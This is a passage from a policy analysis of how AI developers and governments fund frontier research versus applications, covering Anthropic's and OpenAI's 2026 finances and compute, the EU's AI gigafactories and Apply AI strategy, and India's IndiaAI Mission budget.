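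The fall shows that investors became less willing to pay for profits that may be years away. It doesn't show that people stopped using AI, since Azure was growing by 48 percent at the time, and it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. An investor could expect AGI by 2029 and still sell Alphabet's shares, because fewer people might see search advertisements if AI answers their questions directly. Competition could also pass most of the gains from AGI to customers, which would hurt shareholders even as the country benefited.

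Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had made a similar distinction in August 2025. SFist quotes him as saying that investors were probably "overexcited" about AI, but that people had also been overexcited about the internet, which turned out to be very important. Share prices can fall because they were too high, even if the technology is as important as investors believed.

So far the companies haven't changed course. Fitzgerald reports that they expect to spend more in 2027, and thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. Even if they cut their spending by a quarter in 2027, they would still spend about a third more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025.

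Washington has left the pursuit of AGI to companies that depend on investors. If a longer fall led those investors to withdraw, frontier research might slow sharply, and the government has no large programme to replace it. Applications would suffer less at first, because cloud companies with idle chips would probably cut their prices, and small manufacturers could then afford computing that had been too expensive.

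The benefit wouldn't last indefinitely. About 65 percent of Google's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for about six years. The rest went on data centres, which can last for up to 40 years. After a long slump, the country would still have the buildings, but someone would have to buy new chips for them.

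## OpenAI and Anthropic: do product sales pay for more general AI?

Anthropic's sales now cover nearly all of its spending, including research, while OpenAI's cover roughly half or less. Both companies sell today's models and spend some of the proceeds on building more general ones. If this works well, a country has less need to choose between applications and AGI, because every firm that buys an AI assistant helps pay for more general AI.

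Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue for July to September was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, so the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of Anthropic's convertible notes, a kind of loan that the lender can exchange for shares. The charge has little bearing on whether customers cover the company's costs.

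OpenAI's figures are less certain because they come from journalists' accounts of what it told investors. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports revenue of $10 billion for the same quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The adjusted figure leaves out some of the company's costs. One is $2.6 billion in share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal. The table adds this pay back to the loss.

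| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.57 billion | at least $13.5 billion |
| Share of operating costs that sales covered | 97% | at most 43% |
| Where the figures come from | unaudited filing | press reports |

Sales covered about 38 percent of OpenAI's costs in 2025, with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes those figures from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. Sales now cover a slightly larger share of costs than before, but OpenAI's adjusted loss still grew by $800 million between the second and third quarters.

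Part of the gap between the companies comes from how they count revenue. Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. This explains why OpenAI's annualised revenue seemed to fall from $70 billion to $50 billion within a month in the autumn. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, treats the $20 billion difference as a shortfall. But sources told Axios that the higher figure had included partner sales in full, as Anthropic's does (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, October 2026). If the same 7-to-5 ratio held for the whole third quarter, Anthropic's method would put OpenAI's revenue at $14 billion and its costs at $27.5 billion. Sales would then cover 51 percent of costs, and the loss would be the same.

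### Who pays for the research?

Anthropic pays for its research mostly with money from customers. Without $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion after paying for the compute it uses for research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's first public filing, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion. So far, investors' money has mainly served as a reserve, which probably helps the company sign large contracts.

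OpenAI's research depends far more on investors, though how much more depends on what it costs to serve customers. If that cost was $6 billion in the third quarter, sales would have left $4 billion towards the remaining $17.5 billion of costs, and investors would have covered the other 77 percent. If it was $10 billion or more, sales paid for none of the research.

The companies' future spending commitments are much larger than their present costs. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That total excludes another estimated $150–175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). OpenAI hasn't published a comparable filing. Its best-known total dates back to November 2025, when Sam Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

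Anthropic doesn't owe the money all at once, since some of its contracts last for up to 20 years. If it paid the $895.4 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, which wouldn't cover that bill even before staff are paid. One more quarter of growth at the latest rate would take annual revenue past $90 billion. Sales to current customers pay for Anthropic's current research, but it will need future customers or investors to pay for the research it has planned.

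### How the companies divide their compute

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving customers (*Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, 2025). It also estimated that most of the $5 billion went to experiments, and only a minor part to the final training runs of released models.

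Outsiders have to estimate this split from scattered evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so counting the chips in their buildings would not show how much compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how the group estimates the compute that five large developers each use for research and inference.

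Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers regularly report how they allocate compute, and it included a snapshot of the company's own allocation. For the week of 13–20 July 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute and research driven by AI about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These are shares of research compute alone, so they don't show how much compute went to customers. A single week may also be unusual, for instance if a large training run has just ended.

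Another figure in circulation, 66 percent of compute for research on new capabilities, comes from a hypothetical example. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses it to show what a company's public disclosure might look like. In a second hypothetical example, a company that has agreed to slow down uses 20 percent of its compute for that research and 51 percent for customers.

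The share of compute that goes to customers has probably risen at Anthropic. Its revenue grew twelvefold in a year, while its spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Suppose a developer growing at these rates had 100 units of compute a year ago, 25 for customers and 75 for research, and now has 400. If each dollar of sales takes as much compute as before, customers need 300 units and research gets the other 100. Research has fallen from 75 percent of the total to 25 percent, but it still has a third more compute than before. If each dollar of sales now takes half as much compute, customers need only 150 units and research gets 250.

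Product sales can therefore help pay for more general AI even as research's share of compute falls. For AGI, the relevant measure is how much compute researchers have compared with what they would have had without customers.

### Why capability sells

Business customers give developers a commercial reason to build more capable models. OpenAI's revenue rebounded in the third quarter as demand picked up for its newer models and its business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said business sales doubled in the quarter and now made up more than half of revenue.

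Anthropic's weaker quarter suggests the same. Its growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, and Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use of its models, with a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Metered customers can quickly shift work to a model they prefer.

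But one quarter's results can't separate the effect of quality from that of other factors. OpenAI also cut its prices aggressively, and Mowshowitz mentions a possible summer lull and complaints about how one of Anthropic's models retains data. Anthropic still added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, against OpenAI's $3.3 billion. Customers may also stay with a model that has fallen behind. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that a benchmark lead fades within six to 12 months but the cost of switching does not.

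Falling prices push developers in the same direction. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research that found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. This helps a clinic that only needs last year's model, but a developer that stopped improving its models would soon be selling something that others offered for much less.

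However, businesses pay for particular kinds of capability. They will pay more for a model that makes fewer programming mistakes, but few will pay extra for one that learns continually or forms new scientific theories, at least until it can do so reliably. Legg's full AGI requires those last two abilities. AI companies therefore earn more from progress towards it only where that progress also makes models better at office work and programming.

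### Coding agents as product and research tool

The overlap is greatest in programming. A coding agent is a program that writes, tests and corrects software with little supervision, and the companies that sell these agents are also among their heaviest users. In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software. It also reported that a typical engineer at the company shipped about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Stewart notes that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has also risen sharply.

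Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress, because some of it may be code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is a better guide to the effect on research. The figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) depends heavily on what counts as leading. Anthropic also estimates that AI-driven research used 12 percent of research compute, possibly because Claude tends to lead projects that need less compute.

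Coding agents are the strongest case for the loop between products and research because a better agent both brings in revenue from software companies and saves time in the developer's own laboratory. Customers also try it on far more kinds of software than the developer owns, and their complaints show where it fails. A developer interested only in AGI would probably have built coding agents anyway, but with less money and fewer testers.

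In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to achieve recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors it will otherwise lose to its rivals. On this reading, an ordinary software business presents one of the main routes to AGI as a commercial necessity.

That plan could eventually bring the two goals into conflict. While people do most of the research, a developer gains a lot from customers' money. If agents did most of it, each chip would produce more research, and the developer would have more reason to shift chips from customers to research. A bank that had built its work around the agent might then face higher prices or wait longer for the newest version.

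### Expensive chips, distractions and slower growth

More customers don't automatically mean more money for research. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its operating expenses by $6.9 billion. Excluding charges for donations, expenses rose by $4.9 billion, so the extra sales only just covered the extra costs.

Anthropic blames its loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter and made a little over two dollars in sales for each dollar spent. According to You, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If the two figures count the same costs, each extra dollar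 of compute brought in about $1.20 of extra sales. Some of that compute went to research, which isn't expected to earn anything in the same quarter, so this doesn't show that Anthropic serves new customers at a loss.

Long contracts would make compute cheaper, and Anthropic is signing them, including five-year leases totalling $125.2 billion in rent for data centres that partners will run for it. But they also increase its risk in later years, because it would have to keep paying even if customers left, which it could avoid by renting month to month.

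The chips may not be available at any price. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* described paying Anthropic customers who hit usage limits and outages because the company's capacity hadn't kept up with demand. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that worldwide demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. As in the earlier example of a Chinese developer with 100,000 chips, sales help research only if the profits buy more chips and some of those go to the researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI can buy chips legally, but they compete for them with each other and with their own suppliers. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own needs first.

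Products also take up engineers' time. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had once called advertising a last resort. By August the advertising business was on course to earn $1 billion a year, about 2 percent of the company's annualised revenue at the end of September. Engineers have to build the system that chooses the advertisements, measures their effect and deals with the advertisers, and very little of that work would help to create AGI. Coding agents are much better evidence than advertising that building products and developing AGI complement each other.

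Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth has also slowed, from 144 percent to 47 percent in the third quarter. Price cuts and discounts explain little of the fall. They cost the company about $600 million that quarter, but without them revenue would still have grown by only about 52 percent. At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year, faster than the company's compute spending has been growing. OpenAI's growth looks weaker. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September and roughly the same two months later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

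### If investors stopped believing in AGI

It is hard to tell how much of investors' money is a bet on AGI. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the spring of 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, about 21 times its annualised second-quarter revenue. An investor who expected coding tools to keep selling well could have paid that price without any view on AGI. But a buyer of OpenAI's shares has to believe in profits that are still far off, and AGI is one of the few things that could make those profits large enough to justify the price.

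Investors were still confident in Anthropic when it sold shares to the public in November. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares rose on their first day of trading even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows, Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. In August, Hutcheson (2026) had judged in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

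If the money stopped, Anthropic could continue for some time. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale, and customer payments roughly cover its running costs. But it would have trouble meeting its commitments, since those funds and the proceeds of the sale together come to about a quarter of what it has committed.

OpenAI would have to cut its costs by about half or raise its prices. It could hardly cut the chips that serve paying customers, because those customers bring in its revenue, so most of the savings would have to come from spending on research and free users. Its models would then fall behind and its business customers could leave, which would reduce revenue and mean even less money for research.

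That spiral depends on only OpenAI losing its funding. If investors gave up on AGI in general, OpenAI's rivals would have to cut research too, and customers would have less reason to switch. Models would improve more slowly, and developers could spend more of their revenue on serving customers. The applications business would probably survive, while the pursuit of AGI would shrink to what customers were willing to pay for, which at Anthropic's present size is still billions of dollars a quarter.

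However, a loss of confidence could reduce several sources of money at once. Anthropic announced that the $65 billion included $15 billion from large cloud companies, and that the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix had also invested. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's investors, suppliers, competitors and customers. If they became pessimistic about AI, they might invest less in Anthropic and buy less from it in the same year.

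### What a government can learn from two companies

Anthropic shows that widespread use of AI can pay for frontier research without a public research budget. A government that helps its firms adopt AI may therefore also be helping its frontier developers, but only a fraction of the money goes to research. Anthropic spends a little under 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute. If a third of that compute went to research, a $1 billion programme of vouchers for AI services would pay for about $200 million of research compute. That would be an added benefit for a government that mainly wanted better-run firms, but one that mainly wanted AGI could get more research for its money by funding it directly.

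The research funding from product sales goes to the country where the developer is based. A hospital in Brazil that pays for Claude helps fund research in California. Countries without a frontier developer therefore have reason to expect better models to buy, but this doesn't show that sales at home would produce a frontier laboratory of their own.

The success of OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't show how often product sales can pay for research on more general AI. Both companies had billions of dollars from investors before they had many customers, and OpenAI still depends on investors. The leading Chinese developers earn far less from AI, despite good models and a huge home market. A government that copied the strategy might end up with a developer that sold too little to pay for its research.

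Governments also know too little about where the compute goes. Anthropic published its accounts because it was selling shares, and securities law is designed to protect investors, who care more about profits than about how many chips train the next model. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log the purpose and chip-hours of every computing job and publish the totals. They think careful auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. A government could then use a few years of these figures to see whether growing sales were giving researchers more compute or taking it away from them.

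## The European Union and India: computing capacity or applications

The European Union and India want AI in their hospitals, farms and factories, but each has announced more money for computing capacity than for applications. Neither has a developer that rivals OpenAI or Anthropic, so their governments must also decide how far to depend on foreign models.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, set out the EU's approach in two documents in 2025. The *AI Continent Action Plan*, published in April, covers computing, data, adoption, skills and regulation. The *Apply AI Strategy*, published in October, covers adoption in more detail. The Commission wants Europe to lead in both developing and using AI, and it doesn't rank one above the other.

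### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU uses the term "AI factory" for a publicly funded supercomputer with staff, data and training courses attached. It is setting up 19 of them, which offer free support to start-ups and small firms, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). EuroHPC JU is the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together.

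A gigafactory is a much larger data centre that private companies would run. In April 2025 the Commission planned up to five, each with more than 100,000 advanced chips. One of its reasons was that it expected the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" that would match human capabilities. The US AI Action Plan doesn't mention AGI, so the EU's stated policy comes closer than that of the US to naming it as a goal.

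The Commission also expected gigafactories to train models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". In November 2026, Z.AI claimed to have matched models about one-hundredth that size with a model that was much smaller still. If developers keep getting more out of smaller models, Europe may need its new chips more for running models for users than for training them.

The official call for bids, published on 30 July 2026, is for up to seven gigafactories. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that each will have at least 100,000 chips. But *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), from the European think tank Open Future, lists three sites of that size and four with at least 75,000. The official text supports the smaller figure, because it asks for three to four times as many chips as the most powerful AI factories,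 which have up to 25,000. The seven sites would then have at least 600,000 chips in total. Each of the larger sites would have about as many chips as Nvidia's Jensen Huang says OpenAI used to train Astra, but would open roughly two years later.

### Paying for hours instead of buildings

The EU and its member states promise to buy computing time from the gigafactories once the machines are running, but they won't pay for construction, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU's purchases can't exceed 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and participating states must at least match them.

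Suppose the computing infrastructure of one site costs €3 billion. The EU can promise up to €510 million, and the states must then promise at least as much. The companies have to raise the full €3 billion, plus the cost of everything else, but they can show their lenders about €1 billion in guaranteed sales of computing time. If they never finish the site, the EU and the states owe nothing.

This arrangement postpones the choice between AGI and applications. A government could give its computing hours to a hospital testing software that reads scans, or to a team training a frontier model. We can't tell which strategy the gigafactories serve without seeing who gets the hours.

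### What the European sums contain

The EU's headline figures mix money it has committed with money it hopes for, and some of them overlap.

| Announced sum | Purpose | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| €200 billion | InvestAI, for AI in general | Investment the Commission hopes to "mobilise"; includes €20 billion for gigafactories |
| €30 billion | Up to seven gigafactories | €20 billion hoped for from private investors; up to €10 billion from the EU and states |
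| €10 billion | Supercomputers and AI factories | Total investment for 2021–2027, a period that began four years before the plan |
| €1 billion | Apply AI Strategy | Money from existing EU programmes |
| €0.7 billion | GenAI4EU, for generative AI in industry and government | Planned grants from existing EU programmes; overlaps with Apply AI |

The EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion of the €30 billion for gigafactories, and the states must match it. That €1 billion comes from the EU's existing budget for 2021–2027. Another €4 billion depends on a budget that the EU hasn't yet adopted. The Commission is also taking the €1 billion for Apply AI from existing programmes for research, digital technology, health and culture.

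The EU's firm commitments to gigafactories and applications are about equal, although the headline sum for gigafactories is 30 times as large. Compute receives more than applications once the AI factories are included, because EuroHPC JU puts investment in those at €2.6 billion. But many of the factories' users are small firms building applications, so not all of that investment should be counted as money for frontier research.

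The whole programme is small by American standards. The €30 billion is equivalent to $34 billion (DW, 2026), which Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spend on capital projects in about 17 days.

### What Apply AI pays for

Only 13.5 percent of EU companies used AI in 2024. The European Commission's Apply AI strategy is meant to raise that share in ten industries and the public sector, which is why the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Adoption Bet* calls it a bet on adoption. The plans include setting up medical screening centres that use AI, helping manufacturers pool their data, and training specialists who know both AI and a particular trade.

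The most practical part is the European Digital Innovation Hubs, a network of more than 250 advice centres that let small firms test a technology before buying it. One hub introduced Canmartex, a small Spanish textile company, to a research centre. Together they developed a camera system that detects faults in knitting machines as they happen, and the project led to a new company. Diffusion depends on this kind of slow, local work, though the Commission chose the example as a success and doesn't report how many such projects fail.

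If the Commission divided the €1 billion among Europe's 2.2 million manufacturing firms alone, each would get about €450, and nothing would be left for hospitals or farms. The money can pay for advice and demonstrations, but firms will have to pay for nearly all of the equipment and training themselves.

Apply AI also includes some frontier research. Its Frontier AI Initiative will run competitions to develop open frontier models and give the teams free time on European supercomputers. In the strategy, the Commission defines AGI as AI "capable of performing any cognitive task that humans can" and calls frontier models a strategic asset. The Commission also wants European firms to adopt European AI where possible. That could help European developers find customers, but a small firm that passes up a cheaper or better foreign product will benefit less from AI.

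### Late bids and unfinished budgets

The Commission had promised to open the bidding for gigafactories by the end of 2025, and EuroHPC JU did so seven months late. It then extended the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December 2026. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that it did so because nobody had bid, but the article appeared three weeks before the original deadline, and companies have little reason to submit an expensive bid early.

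On 5 November the organisers later extended the deadline for one of the tender's two lots to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Eighteen states are taking part. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* reports that France planned to contribute €100 million. If all 18 gave that much, they would raise €1.8 billion, enough to match the EU's first €1 billion but far short of its full €5 billion share.

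In November, Stan (2026) reported in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia and three other firms had formed a group to bid for a site. The Commission also has letters of intent from the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, but BTW Media points out that these aren't orders.

EuroHPC JU expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected the sites to be operating within 18 months, so without further delays they would open around the autumn of 2028. Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. If he is right, the gigafactories will open too late to do much to help Europe reach AGI first, but they could still run and adapt whatever models exist by then.

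### India's budget, line by line

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees (10,371.92 crore, or about $1.25 billion at the time). The government broke down this budget in an answer to the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024).

| Part of the Mission | Crore rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
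| Finance for start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

Compute gets more than six times as much as application development. The Innovation Centre's main job is to develop Indian foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many uses. Compute and the centre account for 63 percent of the budget, while skills, datasets and application development together get 17 percent. The money for start-ups could count as spending on either models or applications, because some start-ups build models and others build products for clinics or farms.

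India's cheap compute helps applications. By December 2025 the Mission had made over 38,000 chips available at a subsidised price of 65 rupees an hour, or about 70 American cents, according to the Press Information Bureau. The original goal was 10,000. A start-up that rents eight chips day and night for a month pays about 374,000 rupees, or just over $4,000. Eight chips for a month are enough to adapt an existing model to read X-rays, for example, but far too few to train a frontier model. All 38,000 chips come to only about half of one of Europe's smaller gigafactories.

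The government has also spent more slowly than the five-year total suggests. An even split would be about 2,074 crore rupees a year. Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget* reports that the government first set aside 552 crore for 2024–25 and then cut this to 173 crore. It allocated 2,000 crore for the following year, which is close to an even share.

### The Economic Survey's advice

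In January 2026 economists at India's finance ministry advised the country against competing at the frontier of AI. In *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of their annual Economic Survey, they argued that India is short of capital, compute and energy, so "pursuing scale for its own sake is neither efficient nor necessary". They recommended many smaller models and applications, each designed for a particular sector.

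The economists thought India's strengths were its data, its large skilled workforce and public institutions that can coordinate many small projects. According to Business Today's *Economic Survey 2026* (2026), they wanted developers to build on the country's digital public services, including the Aadhaar identity system and the UPI payment system. An AI service for farmers could then confirm a user's identity and pay out a subsidy without building either system itself.

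The Survey didn't recommend only buying foreign AI. Outlook Business' *Late Entry An Edge, India Can Chase Inclusive, Resource-Efficient AI Path* quotes its warning that "passive consumption is the riskiest position of all". The Survey also saw some value in India's current attempts to build large models, because engineers learn from them. This strategy puts applications first but leaves some room for model-building as insurance. The Survey is only advice, though, and the Mission's budget, which the cabinet approved almost two years earlier, still gives the most money to compute.

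At an international AI summit in New Delhi a few weeks later, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country would add 20,000 chips to its 38,000. An Indian company, Sarvam, presented a language model with 105 billion parameters, about a seventh the size of Z.AI's GLM-5.4. The model is consistent with the Survey's advice because it was designed for Indian languages and costs much less to run than the largest models.

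### The case for skipping the frontier

The simplest argument for prioritizing applications is cost. Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, a rate that would exhaust India's five-year AI budget in less than 12 days. A government that spent a tenth as much as the leading developers would probably get a model that was already out of date when it was finished. The same money could train many nurses and engineers to use AI.

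A follower also gets a lot for free, because the developer of an open-weight model has already paid for the training run and the failed experiments that came before it. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed ones. A hospital can download it, keep patient data on site and adapt the model to its own forms. It can also switch if a better model comes out next year.

The third argument is local needs, and it is perhaps the strongest one for India. A developer in California earns most from office workers and programmers who pay in dollars, so it has less reason to build a tool that advises farmers, in the Bhojpuri language, about a pest found only in Bihar. India's application programme covers agriculture, health care, climate change, government services and help for people with learning disabilities, and the Press Information Bureau counts 30 applications so far.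 But general models are getting better at smaller languages, so a specialised Indian model is worth building only if it is clearly better or cheaper.

These arguments all depend on the country spending the money it saves by not pursuing the frontier on applications. If it underfunds adoption too, it will have neither frontier AI nor widespread use. The IndiaAI Mission puts only 6.6 percent of its budget directly into developing applications.

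### The case against

The main argument against forgoing frontier AI is that foreign suppliers could cut off access or exploit their position. ChinaTechNews' *EU offers 10 billion euros for seven AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that European leaders worry others could "weaponise" Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The Commission also calls excessive dependence on computing infrastructure outside the EU a risk to economic security.

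The harm from a cut-off depends on what the country loses. If it uses a model on an American company's servers, the company can end the service overnight, and every clinic that relies on it has to return to its old methods. If the country loses access to new chips, its existing ones keep working for several years. If it has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can take it back, though it will gradually fall behind newer ones. A country can therefore protect itself against the worst case quite cheaply by storing good open-weight models and keeping enough chips at home to run them for essential services.

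That protection weakens with time. The best open-weight model is Chinese, and its developer or the Chinese government could decide to stop releasing new ones. If nobody else released comparable models, a country that relied on the Chinese ones would be three months behind on the day of the announcement and 15 months behind a year later. It would then need engineers who know how to train models and might not have any. Kapoor and Saad argue that India's late start already limits its development of AI at home.

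Two events in 2026 show how access to AI models can fail. In the first, Moonshot ran short of capacity and closed Kimi K3 to new subscribers, so a firm that had planned to sign up that week couldn't.

After Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses in December, an Indian bank couldn't buy access to the unreleased models that had found them and use those models to check its own systems for similar faults. Both companies had good reason to keep the methods secret, since publishing them would have helped criminals. But countries without frontier models had to rely on others to tell them about the weaknesses. Open-weight models can't solve this problem if the most dangerous discoveries come in the first few months, before open-weight models catch up.

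But it doesn't follow that India or the EU should build a frontier model to find such weaknesses. They might spend tens of billions and still be a few months behind. Agreeing to share warnings would be much cheaper, although the country that discovers a weakness would decide how fully to honour the agreement.

A supplier can also exploit its customers' dependence without cutting off their access. Suppose a group of hospitals pays €1 million a year for an American assistant, and switching to an open-weight model would cost it an extra €300,000 a year, counting staff time and the loss of quality. The supplier can raise its price by almost €300,000 before the hospitals switch. If they had no alternative, it could raise the price until the assistant was barely worth buying. A domestic frontier model would help the hospitals only if it were better or cheaper for them than the open-weight model.

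The EU's size as a customer also gives it bargaining power. Public purchasing accounts for more than 15 percent of its economy. If member states bought AI together, they could demand notice before a supplier ended a service, or the right to run a copy of the model on European servers. Smaller countries would find such terms harder to get.

The arguments against skipping the frontier are good reasons to keep some compute, stored models and skilled engineers at home, but weaker reasons to try to reach AGI first. Telecom Live's *Need bottom-up, sectoral AI deployment rather than scale* reports that India's economists regard American export controls on chips as a barrier to frontier development. A country that trained its own frontier model on imported chips would still depend on the exporter.

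### What a data centre gives its host

The place that hosts a data centre usually gets less of the money than the headline investment suggests. If equipment accounts for the same share of spending on a €4.5 billion gigafactory as it does of Google's infrastructure spending, it will cost around €2.9 billion. Most of that will leave Europe because the chips will be American. The other €1.6 billion will pay for buildings, cooling and power connections, and much of it will go to local firms. When the operator replaces the equipment, the money spent on replacements will also go abroad unless Europe makes competitive chips by then.

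Most of the jobs a data centre creates are temporary. Building one takes large numbers of electricians and construction workers, but running it takes far fewer people. A data centre might also attract engineers who later start companies nearby. That is more likely if local firms and universities use the machines than if a foreign company uses them to serve customers elsewhere.

Tax revenue can be modest, because countries compete for these investments by offering tax breaks. In her February 2026 budget speech, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that use Indian data centres to sell cloud services worldwide. They have to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, whose profits India can tax. Some states add land incentives, such as the subsidised plots and stamp duty exemption that Uttar Pradesh has offered data-centre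 builders.

If the data centre belongs to the foreign company's own Indian subsidiary, tax officials would accept a profit of 15 percent on its costs. A subsidiary that spends $1 billion a year would declare a profit of $150 million and, at a tax rate of about 25 percent, pay about $37.5 million in tax. If its parent made another $1 billion in profit from foreign customers using those machines, India would tax none of it. India may still benefit if the company would otherwise have built in another country, but it loses tax revenue if the company would have come anyway.

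Hosting a data centre doesn't guarantee a country secure access to AI either. A domestic data centre can keep patients' records under the country's own laws and serve local users slightly faster. But the model's owner can stop updating it, and the country that makes the chips can restrict who uses them, as Moonshot's cancelled deal in Indonesia showed.

Europe's gigafactories could have a similar problem. Open Future found that the tender lets large foreign cloud companies become the main early customers, and that the services they provide to their own users may be exempt from the EU's sovereignty conditions. Bidders must explain how they will find more European customers over time. But the Commission seems to doubt that European demand can fill the sites at first, which is awkward for a project meant to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud companies.

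The most valuable part of the European arrangement for the host is the public's guaranteed share of computing time. If the EU and the states each buy up to the 17 percent limit, they can reserve hours worth about a third of the computing infrastructure for researchers, small firms and public services, whoever uses the rest. In return for its tax holiday, India could ask for something similar, such as the right to buy a fixed share of each data centre's hours at cost, with priority in an emergency. A foreign company might accept this more readily than a tax, since it would still be paid for the hours. The government would also need its own copy of a usable model, because reserved chips are of little help in a crisis if a supplier has just withdrawn the only software on them.

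## A bill to ban superintelligence and allow other AI

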